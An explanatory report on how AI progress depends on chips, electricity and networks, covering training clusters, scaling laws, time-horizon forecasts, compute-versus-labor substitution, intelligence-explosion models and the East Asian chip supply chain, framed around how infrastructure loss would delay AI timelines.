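# How AI progress depends on chips, power and networks, and what their destruction would do to AI timelines

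## What do AI systems need in chips, power and networks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialized chips, the data centers that house them, the electricity that runs and cools them, and the network links that let many thousands of chips work on one task. Computing is the largest expense in building frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time. It took 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI. This dependence raises the question of how much later more advanced AI would arrive if a war, a disaster or a deliberate attack destroyed part of this infrastructure.

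"Compute" means computing power. Engineers measure the work in a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications) and a chip's capacity in FLOP per second. An AI chip, or accelerator, does many of these operations in parallel. Most AI computing capacity comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia, whose 2022 H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A hundred thousand H100s running at a third of that peak for 90 days do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Because chip generations differ so much in speed, analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents. A newer chip with 2.5 times the throughput of an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

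### One training run

A model is a set of billions of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models that use 70 to 900 billion parameters at a time and learn from trillions of tokens (pieces of words). Meta divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. In each step, every group runs its own batch of text through its copy and calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The result is called the gradient. The groups then exchange and add up their gradients, and all apply the same sum, so the copies stay identical. A step takes about 20 seconds, so a 90-day run has time for almost 390,000 steps.

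Within a step, the processor needs a constant supply of parameters and intermediate results from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a study of another Meta installation, explains that some operations wait on arithmetic, others on HBM and others on the network. A faster processor doesn't speed up an operation that is waiting for memory.

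The network has to carry the gradients. Each GPU in that installation has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the other GPUs, on a network separate from the one used for general connectivity. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs spreads over several neighboring buildings, and Salpekar and colleagues report that a signal between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a single rack. They therefore keep each copy of the model inside one building and send only gradients between buildings. Every step still waits for the slowest GPU, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out, so one congested link or overheated chip slows the whole run.

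The cluster that Ardestani and colleagues studied has 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs and a power supply of 150 megawatts (MW), or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. The chip itself draws at most 1.2 kilowatts, and much of the rest goes to the network, ordinary processors, storage and cooling. Chips slow down when they get too hot, and cooling them takes the most power in summer. Ardestani and colleagues say that electricity has overtaken chip supply as the main limit on AI, while Epoch AI names HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. These claims are compatible because HBM limits how many chips factories can finish, while electricity limits how many of those chips operators can run.

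Failures are frequent in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, gives the example of 100,000 links between GPUs and network switches. If each link fails once in five years, or about 43,800 hours, the first failure is expected within half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate for all causes at one failure every 18 minutes. In the usual synchronous design, every GPU must be working, so each failure stops the entire run. A restart at 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. Meta's engineers raised the share to 80% by letting the healthy groups of GPUs continue while the broken one restarts, though they could run only one experiment at full scale.

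Such a run can survive a stop because the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters, the state of the routine that adjusts them, and the place reached in the training data. Meta's system writes one to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. If all the machines stop, they restart from the last checkpoint and repeat whatever came after it. Engineers choose the interval to balance time spent saving against work lost. On a smaller run with 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.98 hours of training per abnormal stop. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, saves at every step, which adds less than 0.9% to training time, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). A sudden power cut therefore sets a well-run training job back by minutes or hours, plus the length of the outage and the restart, provided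 the storage survives. Operators can guard against losing the storage by keeping copies elsewhere.

### Training, research and inference

The final training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a developer's research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share of that spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates have wide margins, but the final run's share is well below half for all three.

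Developers also need compute to run finished models, which is called inference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers, at most $0.64 billion to free access, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

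All of these uses contribute to progress. Experiments produce algorithmic progress, which means better methods that let a developer reach a given result with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that new methods for the last stage of training let OpenAI match its GPT-4.5 model at roughly a tenth of the training cost, although the experiments behind such methods needed more compute than before. Analysts multiply physical compute by these efficiency gains and call the product effective compute.

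Inference contributes to AI progress by earning the revenue that pays for more chips. It is also part of training, because in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Researchers now use finished models as assistants, too. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, according to an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

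Developers can shift compute between uses. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all workloads, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer that lost a tenth of its chips could avoid cutting research by turning customers away, for as long as its finances allowed.

### Moore's law and the growth of AI compute

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its work, kept doubling at a steady pace. Moore's law in its usual form puts the doubling time at about two years, which is 41% a year. AI compute has grown much faster than that, as the figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* make clear:

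| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | 1.7 years |
| Computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Part of the gap comes from the chips. Nvidia's leading chip cost six times as much in 2022 as in 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies about a hundred times as much computation per chip. Moore's law alone would have given an eightfold increase. Designers got most of the rest from better layouts for AI arithmetic and from lower precision, since halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have already dropped from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI thinks precision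 can't fall much further.

The larger part of the gap is money. New capacity is the product of what buyers spend and the performance that a dollar buys. In Epoch AI's data on chip sales, spending came to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, and the chips of 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar:

1.63 (spending) × 1.91 (performance per dollar) ≈ 3.1

The chips sold in 2025 had about three times the total computing capacity of those sold in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) separately estimates 2.7-fold growth in newly installed compute, and differences in how the two estimates measure performance and installation may account for the gap. Performance per dollar improved unusually fast in 2025 because buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, after barely improving between early 2023 and mid-2024. Epoch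 AI finds that it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is slower than Moore's law. If spending had stayed flat, the capacity sold each year would therefore have grown at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Faster growth requires buyers to spend more every year and factories to be able to fill their orders.

Training compute for the largest models has grown faster than the supply of new chips. This is possible because developers train for longer and can devote a larger share of the world's chips to one model, but that share is limited.

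### Chip stock and chip flow

The chip stock is all the AI chips already made and still usable. Debates about disruption often call it a stockpile, but most of it is at work in data centers and not in storage. The chip flow is the new computing capacity that the factories turn out per quarter or year. In round numbers of the same order as those of late 2025, with no allowance for wear:

- Factories running: 20 million H100-equivalents, plus 5 million each quarter, make 40 million after a year.
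- Factories stopped: 20 million H100-equivalents are still 20 million after a year, and all of them still work.

Even at a constant rate of production, the stock of AI chips would keep growing for years. Halting production would end that growth but leave existing capacity intact. The capacity in use would still rise for a while after the last factory closed, because chips take weeks or months to go from sale to service.

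### Delay and the grades of disruption

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level may be a test score, the automation of a profession, or a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Delay is how much later AI reaches that level than it would have without a disruption. If a disruption moves a milestone from March 2030 to March 2031, the delay is one year, however long the disruption lasted. The delay can be shorter or longer than the disruption. A six-month outage that disables half of researchers' chips may delay AI by less than six months if they improve their methods in the meantime. A six-month factory closure may delay it by more than six months if manufacturers need years to return to full output.

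How long a delay lasts depends heavily on what is lost. A temporary interruption, such as a power failure or a broken cable, leaves the existing stock of chips intact. The chips sit idle until service returns, and work then resumes from the last checkpoint. The flow of new chips also continues unless the factories have lost power too.

Physical destruction removes part of the chip stock while the means of replacing it survive. In the example above, losing 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would erase about five weeks of factory output and leave the stock about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. Buildings and power connections take longer to replace. Epoch AI puts the construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years, so new chips could be ready long before there was anywhere to install them.

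Losing the ability to rebuild means that the chip factories, their machines or the people who know how to run them are gone and cannot be replaced within a few years. This would cut off the supply of new chips. Data centers elsewhere would keep working, and developers could still train models on the chips they had. But the number of chips in use would stop growing once the last deliveries were installed, and chips that wore out or burned could not be replaced until someone rebuilt the industry.

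## How closely does AI progress follow computing power?

AI developers decide how large a model to train with the help of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the compute that goes into its training. The error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Training lowers the loss towards a floor, which exists because text is partly unpredictable, and the distance to that floor follows a power law:

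loss − floor ∝ compute^(−a)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent a of 0.093 for small language models of modern design. At that value, ten times as much compute removes 19% of the remaining distance, and another tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left. The widely used Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), measured on different text, has a steeper exponent of 0.154, or 30% per tenfold increase. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had favored more parameters and less text.

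Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not which tasks it can do. Forecasts of AI timelines need a measure of ability, and many use time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

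### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the assumption that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithm quality. If a discovery halves the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. At this stage, F can be any smooth function.

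A second equation describes where better algorithms come from. E is the compute that developers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder improvement becomes as the easy discoveries run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stayed the same, this rate would fall as A rose. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, because E^λ and A^β grow equally fast only at that ratio.

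The two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and A grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. If γ is also constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025, because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in those years.

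They put γ at about 0.45 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. The equation uses logarithmic growth rates, so slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves the rate, because compute then doubles once a year instead of twice.

| | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 3.5× | 1.9× |
| Effective compute per year | 14× | 3.7× |
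| Time horizon per year | 3.3× | 1.8× |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 7 months | 14 months |

Whitfill and colleagues derived their estimate of 3.5-fold a year from the same equations and METR's data, so its agreement with METR's seven months is not independent confirmation. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

### Evidence and projections

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, and estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should show parallel straight lines. A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation among the 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks.

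The lines flattened somewhat at the top. The three Llama models were all trained on the same amount of text, although the largest has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, so training the largest used compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

This is reasonable support for a constant γ across about four orders of magnitude of compute. It can't test the second equation, because algorithms don't change within a family. The historical record can't test it either. Compute and research staff both grew quickly over the same years, so either could have driven the algorithmic progress behind the steady trend in time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

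The projections use OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that forecast, an AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow period. The delays are longer still if γ declines as compute rises, as the flattening hints it might. In that version, the one-week milestone at 50% reliability is seven years late, compared with two years in the main one.

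Results since then point to faster growth. Anthropic reported a 40-hour horizon in AI research for its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Forty hours is two doublings short of a working month, so a trend that reaches one month in 2029 would not reach 40 hours until around 2028. The comparison is rough because the figure is the developer's own, and Cunningham and colleagues note that models beat people at optimization problems but often fail at complex debugging. Forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028.

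These results suggest that horizons can grow faster than their past relationship with compute implies. This could be because γ has risen, new training methods came into use, or AI has begun to speed up AI research. The results don't test the effect of a slowdown in compute, which was not expected before 2028.

### A sudden loss of compute

The projections describe compute that grows more slowly, whereas a disaster or an attack would suddenly reduce the amount of compute. In the equations, C and E would fall, but A would not, because the algorithms would survive in code, papers and researchers' memories. Finished models would also survive if someone had kept a copy, so the loss would affect the next model but not the best time horizon already achieved.

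Suppose half of all compute disappears and the rest keeps growing fourfold a year. If the next training run lasts as long as planned, it has half the compute and yields a time horizon 27% shorter than it would have been. Since effective compute grows 14-fold a year, this is a setback of about three months. But experiments also have half as much compute, so algorithms improve more slowly, and the setback grows to six months, the time compute takes to double. With 90% of compute gone, the setback starts at 10 to 11 months and grows to 20.

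These delays would be shorter if the chip factories survived. The factories would keep delivering as many new chips as before, and each delivery would increase the smaller stock by a larger percentage. Developers could also make up for having half the chips by training for twice as long.

The equations look worse for a world in which every chip survives and no new ones arrive. With E constant, A still rises, but ever more slowly:

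A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the initial growth rate of A. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes β to lie between 0.3 and 1 in a related model. With that range and 3.5-fold initial progress, three years without new chips would make algorithms 5 to 12 times as efficient, against 43 times on the old trend. The time horizon would become two to three times as long, against 35 times on the trend. So within these equations, a long stop in the growth of compute costs more than the one-time loss of half of it. That conclusion depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress.

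### Do better algorithms need more compute?

According to one estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To check this and find where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. The combined gain from all the innovations they tested was a factor of 7.9, and including other advances from the literature, such as better data, raised the total to less than 100.

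Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that some advances save more compute at larger scale. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. The switch to Chinchilla scaling multiplies that gain by another 3.7. Together, the two advances make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could account for.

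If this is right, much of what looked like steady discovery of better algorithms came from growing compute, which increased the benefit of two ideas. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Such limits would also make good ideas harder to recognize, since an idea that helps only large models shows little benefit when tested on small ones.

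The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget was about a million times the 10^16 FLOP at which its fitted curves begin. Raising or lowering the measured difference between the two designs by 25% still left the two advances accounting for most of the gains. But the study ends in 2023, so it omits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

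Cunningham and colleagues offer a different explanation for the same pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large-scale training because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for such algorithms. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that get more from small training runs, as university laboratories do now and as Chinese developers with limited access to chips have had to. On this view, a shortage would redirect research, and progress might recover after a slow start. No one has directly measured how fast the redirected research would advance.

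A developer that suddenly lost nine-tenths of its compute would still use a transformer, which beats the LSTM even in tiny models. The immediate drop in performance would therefore follow the scaling law for current models. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found would matter more in the years afterwards, when developers would have to find and test new ideas on a smaller scale.

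### Can research labor replace compute?

AI research combines thinking with experiments. Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the result. An example with equal weights shows the difference. Compute stays fixed, and research labor, human or AI, grows a hundredfold or without limit:

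| σ | Research effort with 100× labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.87 | 6.8× | about 100× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For every 1% fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

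Their second calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. If research requires experiments on models nearly as large as the largest ones, each experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow, even while each operation gets cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

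The data aren't good enough to choose between the two calculations. There are only 27 yearly observations, from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which fits badly with that ratio. A constant ratio also fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, but the second calculation only works if that number varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result could be badly wrong.

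Researchers who are short of chips can design experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them and extrapolate from small models to large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the compute for one full-scale experiment would be enough for a thousand of them. The main objection is that the value of some ideas becomes clear only at scale, as was partly true of the transformer. How much more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips therefore depends on how reliably researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests, and on whether AI systems doing research would predict them better than people.

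The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, falls between the two estimates. It treats coding labor and experimental compute as slight complements. METR gives the median setting as −0.15 on a related scale, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87. In the first of the model's three stages, AI automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research, and its own improvement determines the pace.

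In this model, better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste makes up for part of the shortage by making each experiment more valuable. In some simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate, and within months AI goes from matching the best human researcher to far surpassing people at almost everything. In others, the acceleration fades until more compute arrives. A later update by the AI Futures Project accounts for the training a company needs before it can use a new algorithm, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely. Other forecasters have used this model to estimate the effect of strikes on data centers.

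METR's simpler version has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its software equation is easy to apply to a loss of compute:

research output = (effective labor)^α × compute^ζ

Effective labor is the number of human researchers divided by the share of the work that AI can't yet do. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, each person accomplishes as much as a hundred did before. METR assigns labor 12% to 35% of the combined weight of the exponents on labor and compute, and compute the rest. In the middle of METR's ranges, a hundredfold increase in effective labor multiplies research output by only 2.6, while losing half the compute lowers it by 38%. Offsetting that loss would require almost ten times as much effective labor. The required increase is about fourfold if labor's weight is 35%, and about 160-fold if it is 12%.

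These weights are educated guesses, as METR states. In its median forecast, AI still automates 99% of AI research and development in 2032, but this assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and keeps growing afterwards.

### The software-only intelligence explosion

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI progress would accelerate on a fixed set of chips. AIs that do research would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, who would find the next improvements sooner. If this happened, a halt in chip production would matter much less to AI timelines than the equations of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker imply.

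The loop accelerates only if discoveries come faster than the remaining problems get harder. The usual measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r is also above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, and the larger workforce more than doubles efficiency again. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that r is probably above 1 because AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. For OpenAI alone, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95.

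With compute fixed, an explosion requires a higher r if labor is a poorer substitute for compute. At σ = 1, the required r is 1 divided by labor's weight in research. That is 1.5 if labor's weight is two thirds, as in the estimate for OpenAI, and almost 3 if it is 35%, the top of METR's range. Whitfill and Wu show that below σ = 1, an explosion requires past discoveries to make further ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off. They consider this implausible.

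Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the abilities of existing AI models. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between the index and compute. With compute and human labor held fixed, progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own if one index point raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is 9% per point.

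The loop is too weak on these numbers, but a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse that result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold progress a year. Using it in place of the tripling lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, gives 4.4% per point, which is below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so a shortfall in 2026 doesn't rule out an explosion later.

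An experiment on a real research task gives some reason for doubt. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing results. The agents may have been finding only the easy improvements, in which case later models could get further before they stall.

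Even a successful intelligence explosion would depend on the surviving chips, because AI researchers run on them. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, the number of AI researchers equals algorithmic efficiency times the compute available to run them, divided by the compute that one of them needs. Destroying half of a developer's chips would therefore halve its AI workforce as well as its experiments. Better algorithms could restore the workforce but not the experiments. At 3.5-fold progress a year, efficiency doubles in under seven months, and a developer that had already automated its research might need less time. If σ is above 1, the loss of experiments slows the acceleration without preventing it. If σ is below 1, the compute for experiments limits what any number of AI researchers can achieve, and losing half the chips halves that limit.

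## Where do AI chips come from, and what is hard to replace?

The flow of new AI chips depends on a chain of companies, most of them in East Asia, and it can't exceed what the scarcest step allows. At some steps, one company has nearly the whole market. Around the beginning of 2026 the chain looked roughly like this:

| Step | Main suppliers | Main locations | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity in use |
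| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | ASML: 100% |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan | TSMC: about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Nearly 100% between the three, with SK Hynix the largest |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | TSMC: about 95% |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Mostly Taiwanese companies |

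### From design to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips. A design consists of computer files and the knowledge of the engineers who wrote them, so it would survive the loss of a factory. But engineers fit each design to one manufacturer's process, and switching manufacturers means redoing much of the work.

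TSMC's factories, called fabs, make chips by building up circuits in layers on silicon wafers. For the finest layers they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. Epoch AI notes that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. One machine weighs about 165 tons.

A finished 12-inch wafer holds dozens of usable AI dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The industry calls this part of the chip "logic" to distinguish it from memory. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading AI chips of 2025 used the 5 nm and 3 nm families.

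SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor, mainly in South Korea. Micron, an American company, makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. AI chips need more HBM with each generation. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and its later B300 has 288. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by the last quarter of 2025, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for logic.

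Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one working chip. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic and the memory. Nvidia's Rubin processor combines two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way. TSMC does about 95% of the world's advanced packaging, according to 聯合新聞網's *紐時：美國先進封裝仍幾乎仰賴台積電 成為AI重大瓶頸*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting.

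Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. This step is the easiest to move because several companies do it in several countries, and the machines it needs are less specialized than those in a fab.

Epoch AI assumes that a fab finishes a chip's logic about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. On that schedule, if every logic fab stopped on the same day, packaging plants could keep delivering new chips for about ten weeks.

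### Which supplies could AI take from other buyers?

Epoch AI first estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Its more detailed estimate is about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The estimates differ partly because the first assumes that fabs make the logic 16 weeks before a chip ships, so it compares AI demand with the smaller wafer output of earlier months.

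Most of the remaining logic goes into phones, PCs and network equipment. If some of the supply of logic wafers were lost, AI companies could try to outbid those buyers. AI chips use nearly all CoWoS and HBM, so a shortage of either would reduce the output of AI chips almost at once.

Suppose a disaster removes 30% of the supply of one input, and the four designers obtain everything they need from what remains:

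| Input lost | AI designers' share in 2025 | AI chip output after a 30% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 100% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 80% |
| HBM | 90% | 78% |

After the loss of logic wafers, the four designers would need 14% of the surviving wafers instead of 10% to keep up AI production, and everyone else's supply would fall by a third. After a loss of packaging or memory, AI output would fall by about a fifth even if the designers took all of the remaining supply. The real drop would probably be larger, because the designers couldn't take all of the share they don't currently use. Epoch AI explains that this share includes demand from other AI chip designers, unused capacity and errors in the estimates.

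The round numbers used earlier for the chip stock illustrate the delay. With 20 million H100-equivalents in use and 5 million more added each quarter, the stock reaches 60 million after two years. If 20% fewer are added each quarter, it reaches 52 million, a level it would otherwise have reached about five months earlier.

AI companies could afford to outbid others for logic. The four designers spent about $7 billion on it in 2025, in Epoch AI's estimate, while buyers spent about $196 billion on finished AI chips. If wafer prices doubled and the designers passed on the whole increase, AI chips would cost less than 4% more. Makers of cheap phones and PCs would find a doubling of wafer prices much harder to absorb.

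But TSMC might not sell to the highest bidder. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company avoids sudden price rises because its customers have to survive and trust it, and that it works with them to balance supplies between AI accelerators and ordinary processors. AI data centers also need ordinary processors, which use the same advanced processes as accelerators. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools, have increased this need. Taking wafers from makers of server processors would therefore harm AI data centers, unlike taking them from phone makers.

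The reserve of logic wafers has also been shrinking. In 2025, Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. But Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to 3 nm, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, smartphones brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, brought in 66%. When TSMC presented its fourth-quarter 2025 results, management called the company's own wafers the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Management was answering a question about electricity, though, and didn't compare wafers with memory.

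HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so its makers can produce more of it by shifting wafer capacity from other DRAM. One wafer of HBM takes as much factory capacity as three wafers of standard server memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. The makers would also need more equipment for stacking and testing. Designers could instead put less HBM on each chip, but the processor would then wait for data more often.

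### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show how the tightest constraint changed within a year:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging constraints eased because TSMC added capacity quickly. It could process 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. The quarterly shares are less reliable than the annual ones because they depend on guesses about when Nvidia used the parts in its inventory. But the change of direction fits other reports, including reports that stocks of an older type of CoWoS built up in mid-2025.

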